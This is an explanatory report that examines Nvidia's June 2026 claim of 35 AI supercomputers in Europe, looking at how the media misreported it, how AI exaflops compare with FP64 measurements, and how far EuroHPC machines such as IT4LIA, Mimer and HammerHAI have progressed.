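# Nvidia's June 2026 announcement of 35 AI supercomputers in 23 European countries

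## What Nvidia announced in June 2026

On 22 June 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to run artificial intelligence, announced that a record 35 supercomputers with its technology were "in development" in Europe. The announcement came on the opening day of ISC High Performance, a yearly supercomputing conference and trade fair in Hamburg. The compilers of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, also present their summer list at ISC, and StorageNewsletter's *Recap ISC 2026* includes the 67th edition in the event's news.

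Besides the 35 machines, Nvidia's claims included 23 countries, more than 3 million researchers, 800 "AI exaflops" of computing power, and a share of over 90% in Europe's "AI factory buildout". It described the machines together as Europe's largest one-year expansion of supercomputers. News sites in several languages repeated these numbers within days, often in a form Nvidia had not used.

### The terms

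A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors connected by a fast network so they can work on a single problem together. According to the European Commission's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, the largest machines, called "exascale", perform more than a billion billion operations per second, while an ordinary laptop performs ten billion. One such machine matches roughly a hundred million laptops. Scientists mostly use supercomputers to run simulations, such as of the climate or the behavior of a molecule, and call the field high-performance computing, or HPC.

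Most of the speed of recent supercomputers comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor (a CPU) does fewer, more varied ones in quick succession. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same kind of arithmetic suits AI, and GPUs are now the main hardware used for it. The machines in Nvidia's announcement mostly use its Blackwell GPUs or the older Hopper ones.

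Such a machine does two kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing a large body of data, such as text, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. This can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A single answer takes little computing, but a popular service may have to produce millions a day. Nvidia quotes a higher speed for inference than for training because inference tolerates less precise arithmetic.

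Much of the public money comes through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a Luxembourg-based legal and funding body that the EU set up in 2018. It pools the resources of the EU, more than thirty countries and three private partners, on the reasoning that no European country can develop world-class supercomputers alone. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is about €7 billion. According to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*, it has procured twelve supercomputers so far.

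In the EU, "AI factory" is an official term for a public centre that combines an AI supercomputer with data, training and expert help, chiefly for startups and small companies, which get the support free. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added AI factories to EuroHPC's tasks on 17 June 2024 (EuroHPC JU, 2024). According to the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025), 16 member states had 19 AI factories between them by October 2025. Thirteen further countries had "antennas", which give their users remote access to the factories' machines.

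Nvidia uses the term "AI factory" more broadly than the EU does. Nvidia's *What Is an AI Factory?* applies it to any specialised computing infrastructure that handles AI from data intake to high-volume inference, and one of its examples belongs to Telenor, a Norwegian telephone company. A share of "Europe's AI factory buildout" could therefore be a share of the EU's 19 centres or of something much larger.

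### The wording of the press release

*Europe Unveils a Record 35 New NVIDIA AI Supercomputers* (Nvidia, 2026) is a press release with a four-point summary and a longer main text, and the claims in the two differ slightly. The central claim, in the main text, is that "a record 35 NVIDIA AI HPC supercomputers are in development across Europe". The number 23 appears only in the summary, where Nvidia lists five projects "and more" that are building on its infrastructure "across 23 countries". This is a looser claim than saying that the 35 supercomputers are in 23 countries. The figure of over 90% also appears only in the summary. In the main text, Nvidia wrote that its Blackwell and Hopper platforms power "the majority" of the AI factory buildout, which is compatible with the summary but much weaker.

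"In development" can cover anything from a signed contract to a machine in its last tests, and Nvidia did not announce 35 finished machines. It gave no opening dates and described its examples largely in the future tense: Barcelona "will expand" its supercomputer, and the Swedish centre "will deploy" 400 GPUs. The release also includes a notice under US securities law that classes the company's expectations about the performance and availability of its products as forward-looking statements, "not guarantees of future performance". Listed American companies routinely publish such notices, so this one deserves little weight.

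The word "new" also doesn't fit all 35 machines. In a post from the same week, *NVIDIA Powers Over 400 of the World's 500 Fastest Supercomputers*, Nvidia repeated the sentence about 35 machines in development and counted JUPITER among them. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, was already running and ranked fifth in that week's TOP500 list. The Barcelona project is an upgrade of an existing supercomputer, MareNostrum 5.

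Nvidia gave the figure of 800 AI exaflops for the AI factory buildout, "with 800 AI exaflops deployed or announced since last year". An AI exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, counted at the low precision that AI tolerates. The total goes back to last year and includes computers that already work. The 35 machines are spread over national supercomputing centres and universities as well as AI factories. The two groups presumably overlap a good deal, but Nvidia did not write in the release that the 35 together make up the 800. The five projects for which it gave speeds total 125 exaflops for training or 241 for inference, and a single Italian machine, IT4LIA, accounts for about two thirds of either sum.

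### How the news changed the claims

Several outlets merged the two statements. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*, wrote of "35 brand new supercomputers offering 800 Exaflops of compute", although the article retains the phrase "deployed & announced" a few lines later. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Plans Major AI Supercomputer Expansion Across Europe With 35 New Systems* attributes as much as 800 exaflops to the new deployments "together", and the Italian site TecnoAndroid described one plan with 35 machines, 23 countries and a total capacity of up to 800 exaflops. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA: Europe Unveils Record 35 AI Supercomputers* only partly merged them, saying that the new systems "collectively contribute to" a total of more than 800 exaflops. This may well be true, though Converge Digest added the "more than".

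Other reports got the timing wrong. Neowin's *NVIDIA announces 35 new AI HPC supercomputers across Europe* says all 35 are "planned to open throughout Europe this year". The mistake probably came from the phrase "one-year expansion", which Neowin also applied to AI infrastructure in general, including commercial data centres, rather than just to supercomputers. 科技刀哥 (2026), a Chinese columnist on the portal Ifeng, also wrote in *英伟达将在欧洲部署35台全新AI超级计算机* ("Nvidia will deploy 35 new AI supercomputers in Europe") that Nvidia would build the machines and switch them on this year. The column matches Neowin's article nearly paragraph for paragraph, so one very likely derives from the other.

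The buyers' own schedules don't support this. In March 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) expected HammerHAI, a machine in Stuttgart, to start operating in the second half of the year. For Mimer, in the Swedish city of Linköping, EuroHPC JU (2026) promised in April only that installation would start in 2026.

Some articles were inaccurate only in the headline. Gibson (2026) is titled *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers*, but its first sentence keeps the wording "in development". Other articles were careful. The Quantum Insider's *Europe Expands Quantum-GPU Computing as NVIDIA Announces 35 New AI Supercomputers* (2026) preserves the wording "deployed or announced". The analyst Harold, in *European AI factories everywhere, still Nvidia*, mentions the 35 machines and the 800 exaflops in separate statements and calls Nvidia the "technology supplier" for much of the new capacity.

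That description is more accurate than the one in the South Korean outlet Digital Today, which reported that Nvidia "is building" the 35 supercomputers. Nvidia's publicity may have encouraged that idea. In the press release's title, Europe unveils the supercomputers, but on its page about the conference Nvidia changed the headline to "NVIDIA Unveils a Record 35 New NVIDIA AI Supercomputers".

### Who supplies, builds, owns and hosts the machines

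Nvidia sells the processors, which include GPUs and its own Grace CPUs, and much of the equipment that connects them, including InfiniBand, a type of network that carries data between servers. It also sells software, including code libraries and ready-to-run AI models. Other companies build the supercomputers from these parts, and mostly public bodies order, pay for and run them.

IT4LIA, in Bologna, is the fullest example of how the work is divided. On 22 April 2026, two months before the Hamburg conference, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that it had signed the contract for this machine with Dell and the Italian firm E4 Computer Engineering. Dell manufactures the hardware, and E4 assembles it into a working system. Nvidia supplies the network and the GB200 NVL4, a server unit with four Blackwell GPUs, and VAST Data supplies the data platform. One section, reserved for inference, will use chips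 from two European companies, Axelera AI and SiPearl, so Mujtaba's description of the 35 supercomputers as "all-Nvidia" is inaccurate for IT4LIA, the largest machine that Nvidia described. CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities and public institutions, will host and operate the computer. EuroHPC pays half the cost, and the Italian research ministry co-finances the project.

The other EuroHPC projects in the release follow the same pattern. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5's AI Capabilities* (2026) is the source for the Barcelona project.

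| Project | Builder | Host | Who pays | Contract announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Spain | Consortium under FSAS Technologies and Telefónica | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | EuroHPC half; Spain, Portugal and Türkiye half | 26 January 2026 |
| HammerHAI, Germany | HPE | High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) | EuroHPC half; German federal and state ministries half | 16 March 2026 |
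| Mimer, Sweden | Bull | NAISS, the national academic supercomputing body, at Linköping University | EuroHPC half; Swedish Research Council half | 21 April 2026 |
| IT4LIA, Italy | Dell, with E4 as integrator | CINECA, Bologna | EuroHPC half; Italian research ministry co-finances | 22 April 2026 |

All four contracts were public before Nvidia spoke in Hamburg, and EuroHPC had selected the Stuttgart, Linköping and Bologna projects in December 2024. Nvidia's June announcement added only the total. EuroHPC did not mention Nvidia in two of its four contract notices, those for Barcelona and Linköping.

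The buyers own and control the machines. Nvidia described Mimer as owned by EuroHPC, and NAISS, the Swedish host, explains in *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory* that it and EuroHPC will each control and allocate half of the machine's resources. In Blue Swan, the remaining project among Nvidia's five, the state of Bavaria is installing 1,000 GPUs at two computing centres, in Erlangen and near Munich, to develop its own AI model. Nvidia did not say who owns the other machines, but most are presumably public too, since it placed them in national centres, AI factories and academic institutions.

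### Open questions

The release does not list the 35 supercomputers. It describes five projects in four countries, leaving about 30 machines and 19 countries unnamed. Nvidia may have counted partner countries as well as sites. For example, Portugal, Türkiye and Romania are partners in the Barcelona AI factory, and Austrian and Slovenian institutions participate in IT4LIA. Nvidia also did not define an "Nvidia supercomputer". In its post about the TOP500, it credited itself with more than 400 of the 500 machines, but only 238 of those have Nvidia GPUs. Many of the others use only its networking.

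The 800-exaflop total is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's announcement a year earlier that European cloud and technology companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, would deploy more than 3,000 exaflops of Blackwell systems (Nvidia, 2025). If "deployed or announced since last year" covered every system with an Nvidia chip, the total should be several times larger. Nvidia must have left out most of those commercial plans, counted from a later date, or measured differently, and it did not explain which.

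It is also unclear whether the 3 million researchers are people who will use the machines or everyone who would be eligible to apply. Nvidia did not specify whether it measured Europe's "largest one-year expansion" by number of machines, money or speed, or which twelve months it meant.

In the release, the Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, spoke of an "independent" AI model, and CINECA's Gabriella Scipione spoke of Europe's "technological autonomy". Both were praising computers that depend on an American company's chips. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) reports that four months after Hamburg, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was urging Europe's AI industry to get going and promoting a modular system for quickly building the data centres that the continent still lacked.

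## What an AI exaflop measures

The 800 AI exaflops in Nvidia's press release are not comparable to the one exaflop of JUPITER, the German machine that became Europe's first exascale computer. Both figures count arithmetic operations per second, but the highest AI speed that Nvidia advertises for a Blackwell GPU is 500 times the same chip's speed in traditional scientific arithmetic. Most of that difference comes from calculating with shorter numbers, and a final factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip some zeros.

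### Shorter numbers

A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits, and an exponent that places the point. A teraflop is a trillion of these operations per second, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. None of these units specifies how many digits the numbers have.

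FP64, the standard format in scientific computing, uses 64 bits for each number, enough for about 16 decimal digits. FP8 uses eight bits, which allow only 256 patterns. FP4 uses four bits, which allow 16 patterns, and its positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The computer must round any number the format cannot represent to one that it can.

In FP64, pi is 3.141592653589793. The most common version of FP8 has no values between 3 and 3.25, so pi rounds to 3.25. In FP4 it rounds to 3. An error of 3 to 5% may be harmless in a single multiplication, but rounding can ruin a long sum. Between 16 and 32, the same FP8 format contains only the even numbers, so 16 + 0.5 rounds back to 16. If a program stores its running total in FP8, starts at 16 and adds 0.5 a thousand times, the total is still 16, when it should be 516.

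AI models tolerate low-precision numbers because each output depends on thousands of products, whose rounding errors partly cancel. To limit the error further, GPUs usually multiply at low precision but keep the running total at a higher precision, which avoids the problem in the example. Blackwell GPUs also support "microscaling" formats, in which a small block of numbers shares a scale factor, so that the few FP4 values can cover the range the block needs.

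Training needs more precision than inference because it makes many tiny adjustments to the model, and rounding can erase them as it did the 0.5. Many scientific simulations need even more precision than training.

A chip calculates faster with shorter numbers because the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more of them fit on the chip, and because there is less data to move.

### Nvidia's ratings and sparsity

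In its data sheet for the Blackwell generation, Nvidia (2026) rates each GPU in the GB200 NVL4, the four-GPU unit in most of the machines it described, as follows:

| Format | Petaflops with sparsity | Petaflops without (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 20 | 10 |
| FP8 | 10 | 5 |
| FP16 | 5 | 2.5 |
| FP64 | does not apply | 0.04 |

From FP16 downwards, halving the bits doubles the speed. Going from FP64 to FP16 cuts the bits to a quarter but makes the chip more than 60 times as fast, even without sparsity. Shorter numbers alone can't account for this. Nvidia has also given much more of the chip to the specialised units for AI arithmetic, which it calls Tensor Cores, than to FP64.

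Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, which add nothing to a sum. The chip can do this only when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, typically two in every four neighbouring numbers. To get the higher speed, a developer must first set half of the numbers in the relevant parts of a model to zero and then check that the model still works. Any other model runs at the dense speed at best. The higher figure also counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them. For most formats, Nvidia lists only the figure with sparsity in the table and mentions in a footnote that the dense figure is half as high.

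### Peak speed and speed in use

All these ratings are theoretical peaks. Engineers can calculate them without running a program, by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each can complete per clock tick and by the number of ticks per second. In practice, the units often wait for data from memory or another server, so real programs run slower, sometimes much slower.

TOP500 publishes both peak and measured speeds in its ranking. It bases the peak on the advertised clock rate, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The measured speed comes from Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations at FP64. JUPITER achieved 1.000 exaflop out of a peak of 1.226, or 82%. The American machines El Capitan and Aurora reached 64% and 51% of their peaks.

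Linpack suits supercomputers unusually well, since it does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. A second test, HPCG, depends much more on memory speed and is closer to many simulations. JUPITER has no HPCG result, but TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists one for Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with the same type of Nvidia chip. Alps reached 3.67 petaflops, or 0.6% of its 575-petaflop peak.

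The HPL-MxP benchmark is closer to AI arithmetic than Linpack is. It uses the same kind of problem but lets the machine do most of the work at low precision and then correct the result to FP64 accuracy. JUPITER scores 7.92 exaflops on it, eight times its Linpack speed. Rankings of measured speed also depend on precision. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, is more than twice as fast as JUPITER on Linpack, but the two practically tie on HPL-MxP.

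One of the few Blackwell machines with published results is CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. It scored 0.135 exaflops on Linpack and 3.3 on the low-precision HPL-MxP test. Nvidia rates CHIE-4's version of the chip at 37 teraflops for FP64, so the Linpack score implies at least about 3,700 GPUs. At FP4 with sparsity, that many GPUs would have an advertised peak of about 66 exaflops, twenty times the HPL-MxP score. This comparison understates the machine's efficiency, because the test has no sparsity to exploit and probably didn't use FP4. If the run used 16-bit numbers, as is common, the relevant dense peak is about 8 exaflops, and CHIE-4 reached at most 40% of it.

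Training large language models at a third to a half of the dense peak is usually a respectable result. Software settings can matter more than the choice of chip. In *Horizon*, a talk about a new Blackwell supercomputer at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), TACC director Stanzione (2026) reported tenfold differences from the settings of a communication library, particularly when a job spans many servers.

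### The five machines in the press release

Nvidia gave training and inference speeds for each of the five machines it described, but did not mention precision or sparsity. Dividing each machine's speeds by its number of GPUs recovers much of the missing information.

| Machine | GPUs | Training, exaflops | Per GPU, petaflops | Inference, exaflops | Per GPU, petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | over 8,000 | 82 | about 10 | 164 | about 20 |
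| Barcelona | not given | 20 | unknown | 33 | unknown |
| Blue Swan | 1,000 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 22 |
| HammerHAI | 860 | 8 | 9.3 | 15 | 17.4 |
| Mimer | 400 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Total | | 125 | | 241 | |

The inference figures are easier to interpret because only one entry in the data sheet, FP4 with sparsity, reaches 20 petaflops, and no other is close to 17. IT4LIA's figures fit this interpretation well but aren't proof of it. With exactly 8,000 GPUs, its speeds would be 10.25 and 20.5 petaflops per GPU, slightly above the ratings. About 8,200 GPUs would match, but that count is itself deduced from the ratings.

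MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg, which is not in the press release, gives a cleaner test. EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the contract in July 2026, listing 1,008 GPUs in GB200 NVL4 units and an "AI peak performance of over 20 Exaflops". At 20 petaflops per GPU, the rate for FP4 with sparsity, the total is 20.16 exaflops. The European buyer evidently used that rate too, without saying so.

The other machines deviate a little from the ratings. Blue Swan's speeds are 10% above the theoretical maximum for 1,000 GPUs, so the GPU count is probably rounded, and the true number should be around 1,100. HammerHAI and Mimer fall short of the ratings. *Combining HPC and AI to advance potential* (Koller, 2026) lists 215 units with four GPUs each for HammerHAI. At the full rating, these would deliver 8.6 exaflops for FP8 and 17.2 for FP4, too high to round to the stated 8 and 15. The numbers for both machines instead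 fit the data sheet's row for the HGX B200, an eight-GPU server whose chips Nvidia rates at 9 petaflops for FP8 and 18 for FP4. Nvidia nevertheless described both machines as GB200 NVL4 systems. Someone may have used the wrong row, or the operators may plan to run the chips at lower power.

The training figures, at about 10 petaflops per GPU, could be for either FP8 with sparsity or FP4 without it. FP8 seems more likely, since Nvidia's data sheet promotes FP8 for training and FP4 for inference. Either way, the figures overstate the machines' training performance. Developers rarely use sparsity when they train large models, and without it the FP8 peak is 5 petaflops per GPU.

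Barcelona is the only machine whose figures might show which of the two meanings of "training" Nvidia used. Its inference speed is only 1.65 times its training speed, while for the other four the ratio is two or could be two before rounding. Part of the Barcelona upgrade is a newer product, the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia's totals for its 72 GPUs work out to a peak per GPU of 20 petaflops at FP4 with sparsity, 15 at FP4 without it, and 10 at FP8 with sparsity. If "training" always means dense FP4, roughly 950 of the older GPUs and 700 of the newer ones would give exactly 20 exaflops for training and 33 for inference. If it means FP8 with sparsity, every GPU of either type should be twice as fast at inference as at training, so the ratio should be two. It would drop to 1.65 only if Nvidia left sparsity out of the inference speed for the newer chips and included it for the older ones.

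The dense FP4 explanation needs fewer assumptions, but it would mean that Nvidia advertised training speeds in the format it otherwise recommends for inference. An exact GPU count for Barcelona would show which explanation is correct, since one requires about 1,650 GPUs and the other 2,000.

### How many GPUs make 800 exaflops

Nvidia gave even less information about the 800-exaflop total than about the single machines. It did not specify the precision, whether the figure includes sparsity, or whether it refers to training or inference. The five machines account for 125 of the 800 exaflops if Nvidia used their training speeds, and for 241 if it used their inference speeds. That leaves 675 exaflops (84% of the total) or 559 (70%) unaccounted for.

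Nvidia did not say that the remainder belonged to the 30 other supercomputers, but if it did, they would average about 22 exaflops each on the training basis and 19 on the inference basis. The four smaller machines in the table average 11 for training and 19 for inference. The inference basis looks somewhat more plausible, but the argument is weak because a few very large systems could greatly change the average.

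JUPITER may be part of the 800 too, although the press release mentions it only in connection with a simulation of a quantum computer. Its AI speed is much higher than its Linpack result. It contains 24,000 chips of the older Hopper generation, according to the Nvidia blog post *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide* (Porter, 2025). Their contribution to an AI total can be estimated from LISA, an upgrade to the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna that also uses Hopper GPUs. LISA has 166 servers with eight GPUs each (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA*, 2025), and a Cineca slide (2025) puts its speed at 5 exaflops for FP8. That is 3.8 petaflops per GPU, close to Nvidia's FP8 rating for a Hopper GPU with sparsity. At this rate, JUPITER has about 90 AI exaflops. Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic, so the figure would be the same whether the total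 is based on FP8 or FP4.

The number of chips behind 800 exaflops depends on all these choices. If every chip were a Blackwell GPU rated at 20 petaflops, the total would be 40,000 GPUs. At 10 petaflops it would be 80,000, and at the dense FP8 speed of 5 petaflops, the most realistic of these ratings for training, it would be 160,000. Older chips would raise the number. If JUPITER accounts for 90 of the exaflops, the remaining 710 would require 35,500 Blackwell GPUs at 20 petaflops or 71,000 at 10, for a total of roughly 60,000 or 95,000 chips including JUPITER's.

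The same uncertainty applies to the machines' scientific speed. In theory, 40,000 Blackwell GPUs can reach 1.6 exaflops at FP64, and 80,000 can reach 3.2. LineShine alone achieves 2.2 exaflops on Linpack.

### One machine at 300 petaflops and 80 exaflops

Performance figures for a single computer can differ widely, as they do for Horizon, the TACC machine in Stanzione's talk. It has 4,000 Blackwell GPUs in the same GB200 NVL4 units as the European machines. Porter introduced it as a "300-petaflop" system and wrote a few paragraphs later that it could deliver up to 80 exaflops at FP4 precision, which is 267 times as much.

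The 80 exaflops are 4,000 times 20 petaflops, so they include sparsity. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026), updated in late November, lists 20 exaflops at FP16, 40 at FP8 and 80 at FP4. All three match Nvidia's ratings with sparsity, though TACC did not mention sparsity. For a model without suitable zeros, the figures are half as large. Stanzione seems to attach little importance to the 80 exaflops, which his slides list with the comment "if you are into that kind of thing".

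At 40 teraflops each, 4,000 GPUs have an FP64 peak of 160 petaflops, which matches the user guide's figure for the GPU part of the machine. The guide also lists about 288 petaflops for FP64 matrix multiplication by the Ozaki method, which splits each long number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast AI units, and adds the results to recover the accuracy of FP64. The method is useful for programs that mainly multiply large matrices, but much less so for others.

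Horizon also has 4,752 servers without GPUs, each capable of slightly over 13 teraflops, for a total of about 62 petaflops. The whole machine so has around 220 petaflops of ordinary FP64, or around 350 with emulation. The two figures would explain why its advertised speed keeps changing. *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (Stanzione, 2026) listed about 300 petaflops of double precision, another name for FP64. By August, Stanzione's slides had "200-300", and TACC gives 360 on another page.

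Stanzione's August slides also list results for the first 3,072 GPUs to pass their tests: more than 120 petaflops at native FP64, more than 300 petaflops at emulated FP64, and more than 60 exaflops at FP4. The native FP64 and FP4 figures almost exactly match the theoretical peaks for that number of chips. Real programs practically never reach the peak, so these two figures are probably ratings rather than measurements, although the slide has "achieved" next to the native FP64 figure. The emulated speed comes to 98 teraflops per GPU, compared with 72 in the November user guide, so it evidently varies with test conditions.

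Nvidia's product comparisons probably include emulated performance too. In the data sheet, the company projects that a GB200 NVL4 will run Linpack 1.7 times as fast as four chips of the type in JUPITER. But JUPITER's chips averaged about 42 teraflops each in the actual test, more than the 40 a Blackwell GPU can reach natively. Dividing the user guide's 72 teraflops by 42 gives 1.7.

### Which comparisons the unit permits

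AI exaflops work well for comparing machines with the same type of GPU, provided that both figures have the same basis, because they are then roughly proportional to the number of GPUs. Italy's IT4LIA is rated at 82 training exaflops and Mimer at 4, and IT4LIA is in fact about twenty times as large.

The comparison fails when the figures have different bases, even within one document. Porter gave Horizon's speed as 80 exaflops at FP4, but for Solstice, a planned American system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, he gave 1,000 exaflops of "AI training compute". Solstice therefore appears 12.5 times as powerful as Horizon, though it will have 25 times as many GPUs. Similarly, the Cineca slide lists Leonardo, which has about 14,000 GPUs, at 250 petaflops, and its LISA upgrade, which has a tenth as many, at 5 exaflops. Cineca did label the first figure FP64 and the second FP8, so an expert reader can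 tell that LISA is not twenty times the size of Leonardo.

GPUs of different generations can be compared if the figures use the same precision and treat sparsity the same way. IT4LIA's 164 exaflops and JUPITER's one exaflop are figures for different precisions. At FP8 with sparsity, the two machines are about equal, with 82 exaflops for IT4LIA and roughly 90 for JUPITER. At FP64, IT4LIA's 8,200 Blackwell GPUs have a peak of about 0.33 exaflops, little more than a quarter of JUPITER's peak. IT4LIA has a clear advantage only at FP4, which JUPITER's chips don't support.

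AI exaflops are not comparable with TOP500 results. All 500 machines in the November 2026 list together achieved 19.57 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) ("The most boring TOP500 ever, but with a small Chinese surprise"). Europe's 800 AI exaflops would be about forty times that total, which includes JUPITER, still in fifth place according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The TOP500 total is based on measured speeds at FP64, while the 800 AI exaflops are almost certainly theoretical peaks at a small fraction of that precision.

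AI exaflops are most likely to mislead when used to measure growth over time. A Hopper GPU adds just under 4 petaflops to an AI total at FP8, and a Blackwell GPU adds up to 20 at FP4, about five times as much. The switch from FP8 to FP4 alone accounts for a factor of two in that increase. Nvidia projects smaller gains for real work. In the data sheet, it expects a GB200 NVL4 to train a GPT-type language model 2.3 times as fast as four chips of the previous generation, and to run two scientific AI models 1.8 times as fast.

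## Which machines count, and how far each has got

Nvidia counts JUPITER, with 24,000 GPUs, and Sweden's Mimer, with 400, as one supercomputer each. JUPITER was already running when Nvidia made its announcement, whereas EuroHPC had announced the contract for Mimer only two months earlier. Of the five machines Nvidia described, probably only the upgrade to MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona had opened by early December 2026. The upgrade accounts for about a sixth of the five machines' combined training speed.

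### From announcement to inauguration

A public supercomputer goes through several stages, and a news story about any of them can make the machine look new. An announced machine is only a public plan, usually with a site and a budget. A contracted one has a builder, a price and mostly fixed hardware. After delivery, technicians still have to connect the power, cooling and network and test whether the machine performs as promised. It is in service when researchers or companies can run their own programs on it, though a few selected projects often go first. The official inauguration is a ceremony that can come before or after users get access.

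LISA, the upgrade to the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, was inaugurated on 11 June, and users were to get access during the summer, according to EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026). The Swedish supercomputer Arrhenius, in Linköping, was inaugurated three months later, on 8 September, but probably had users first. It entered production in late May, according to NAISS's *Official inauguration of Arrhenius on 8 September* (2026), and EuroHPC JU (2026) confirmed at the ceremony that European users had already begun working on it.

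The early stages take longest. EuroHPC selected its projects in Barcelona, Stuttgart, Linköping and Bologna in December 2024, and each took another 13 to 16 months to reach a signed contract. For Mimer, EuroHPC JU opened the call for tenders in May 2025 and announced the winner in April 2026. Such a machine can be announced in 2024 as a selected project, in 2026 as a contract and in 2027 as a working computer. Nvidia's phrase "largest one-year expansion" could refer to any of these events.

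### The list of 35 and the 23 countries

Nvidia showed the full set of machines only on a map, headed "European NVIDIA AI Supercomputers", that came with the press release. In the caption, Nvidia just repeated that 35 machines were in development. No text version of the names has been found, so only six machines certainly belong to the 35, and the other 29 have to be inferred. The six are the five in the release and JUPITER, which Nvidia included in its post about the TOP500.

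The 23 countries are just as hard to identify. Three of the six known machines are in Germany, and the others are in Spain, Italy and Sweden. If each of the 23 countries has at least one machine, that leaves 12 extra machines, and Germany has two of them. The other 22 countries would share the remaining 10, so most of them would have only one machine.

Only 16 EU member states have an AI factory, so at least seven of the 23 countries must be without one, unless Nvidia counted partners as well as hosts. Those seven could be EU members that have only an antenna, or countries outside the EU. Including the partners in the Barcelona and Bologna projects raises the total for the known machines from four countries to nine, which leaves 14 unidentified.

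A few large projects are certainly not on the map. One is Alice Recoque, the French exascale computer due in 2027, which will have GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD and a network from the French company Bull.

### The five described machines in December 2026

The buyers and hosts published most of what Nvidia left out about the five machines, except for Blue Swan.

| Machine and host | Builder | Nvidia hardware | Contract announced | Planned date | Status in early December 2026 |
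|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Consortium under Fsas Technologies and Telefónica | GB300 NVL72 and GB200 NVL4, number of GPUs not given | 26 January 2026 | Installation in first half of 2026 | Probably open; ceremony planned for 13 October |
| Blue Swan, University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) and Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) | Not named by Nvidia | About 1,000 GPUs in GB200 NVL4 units | Not given by Nvidia | Not given by Nvidia | Under construction in June; later status unclear |
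| IT4LIA, CINECA, Bologna | Dell, with E4 | Over 8,000 GPUs in GB200 NVL4 units | 22 April 2026 | None in the contract notice | Deployment under way in June; no sign of service |
| HammerHAI, HLRS, Stuttgart | HPE | 860 GPUs in 215 GB200 NVL4 units | 16 March 2026 | Delivery in second quarter, service in second half of 2026 | No sign of service |
| Mimer, now Sweden AI Factory, NAISS, Linköping | Bull | 400 GPUs in 100 GB200 NVL4 units | 21 April 2026 | Installation in 2026 | Still to come in September |

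Barcelona is the furthest along. The fullest description of its upgrade to MareNostrum 5 is *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer PaulNostrum 5* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, whose title mistranslates the computer's name. The upgrade adds two sections, one for training language models and one for running them. The hardware, made by the American company Supermicro, occupies the Barcelona centre's Torre Girona chapel, which housed earlier MareNostrum machines, and the data centre that already houses MareNostrum 5. The ministry expected installation in the first half of 2026.

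The evidence that the upgrade has opened comes from a Russian-language news site in Spain. Noticia's *Глава Nvidia приедет в Барселону на открытие новых ИИ-мощностей MareNostrum 5* (2026) ("Head of Nvidia to come to Barcelona for the opening of MareNostrum 5's new AI capacity"), published on 29 September, announced that Jensen Huang and the centre's director, Mateo Valero, would open the upgraded machine on 13 October. It described the new capacity as already in place. Because the article appeared two weeks before the event, it shows only that the opening was planned. Still, it seems safe to assume that the hardware had been delivered, since the organisers were unlikely to invite Nvidia's chief executive otherwise. It is less certain that startups could use the machine from that day, because LISA's ceremony was held before it had users.

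The June press release is almost the only source on Blue Swan. In it, the Bavarian science minister, Markus Blume, said that "we are currently building" the infrastructure at Erlangen, and called it the biggest GPU cluster at any German university. Nvidia gave only a combined total of 1,000 GPUs for Erlangen and the Leibniz centre. It listed an older type of InfiniBand network for Blue Swan than for the machines in Barcelona, Bologna and Stuttgart.

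IT4LIA matters most because it has about two thirds of the five machines' combined speed. On 11 June, EuroHPC JU described it as "currently being deployed". That was only seven weeks after the contract announcement, so the phrase may have meant little more than preparing the building and ordering parts. The contract notice gives no date for delivery or entry into service.

Three other machines give a rough idea of how long IT4LIA might take. Arrhenius took about ten months from its contract in July 2025 to production. LISA took at least 13 months from its contract in May 2025 to its first users, and Barcelona took just under nine if it opened on schedule. If IT4LIA takes nine to 13 months from its contract, it would be ready between January and May 2027. It could well take longer, because it is four to six times as large as any of the three.

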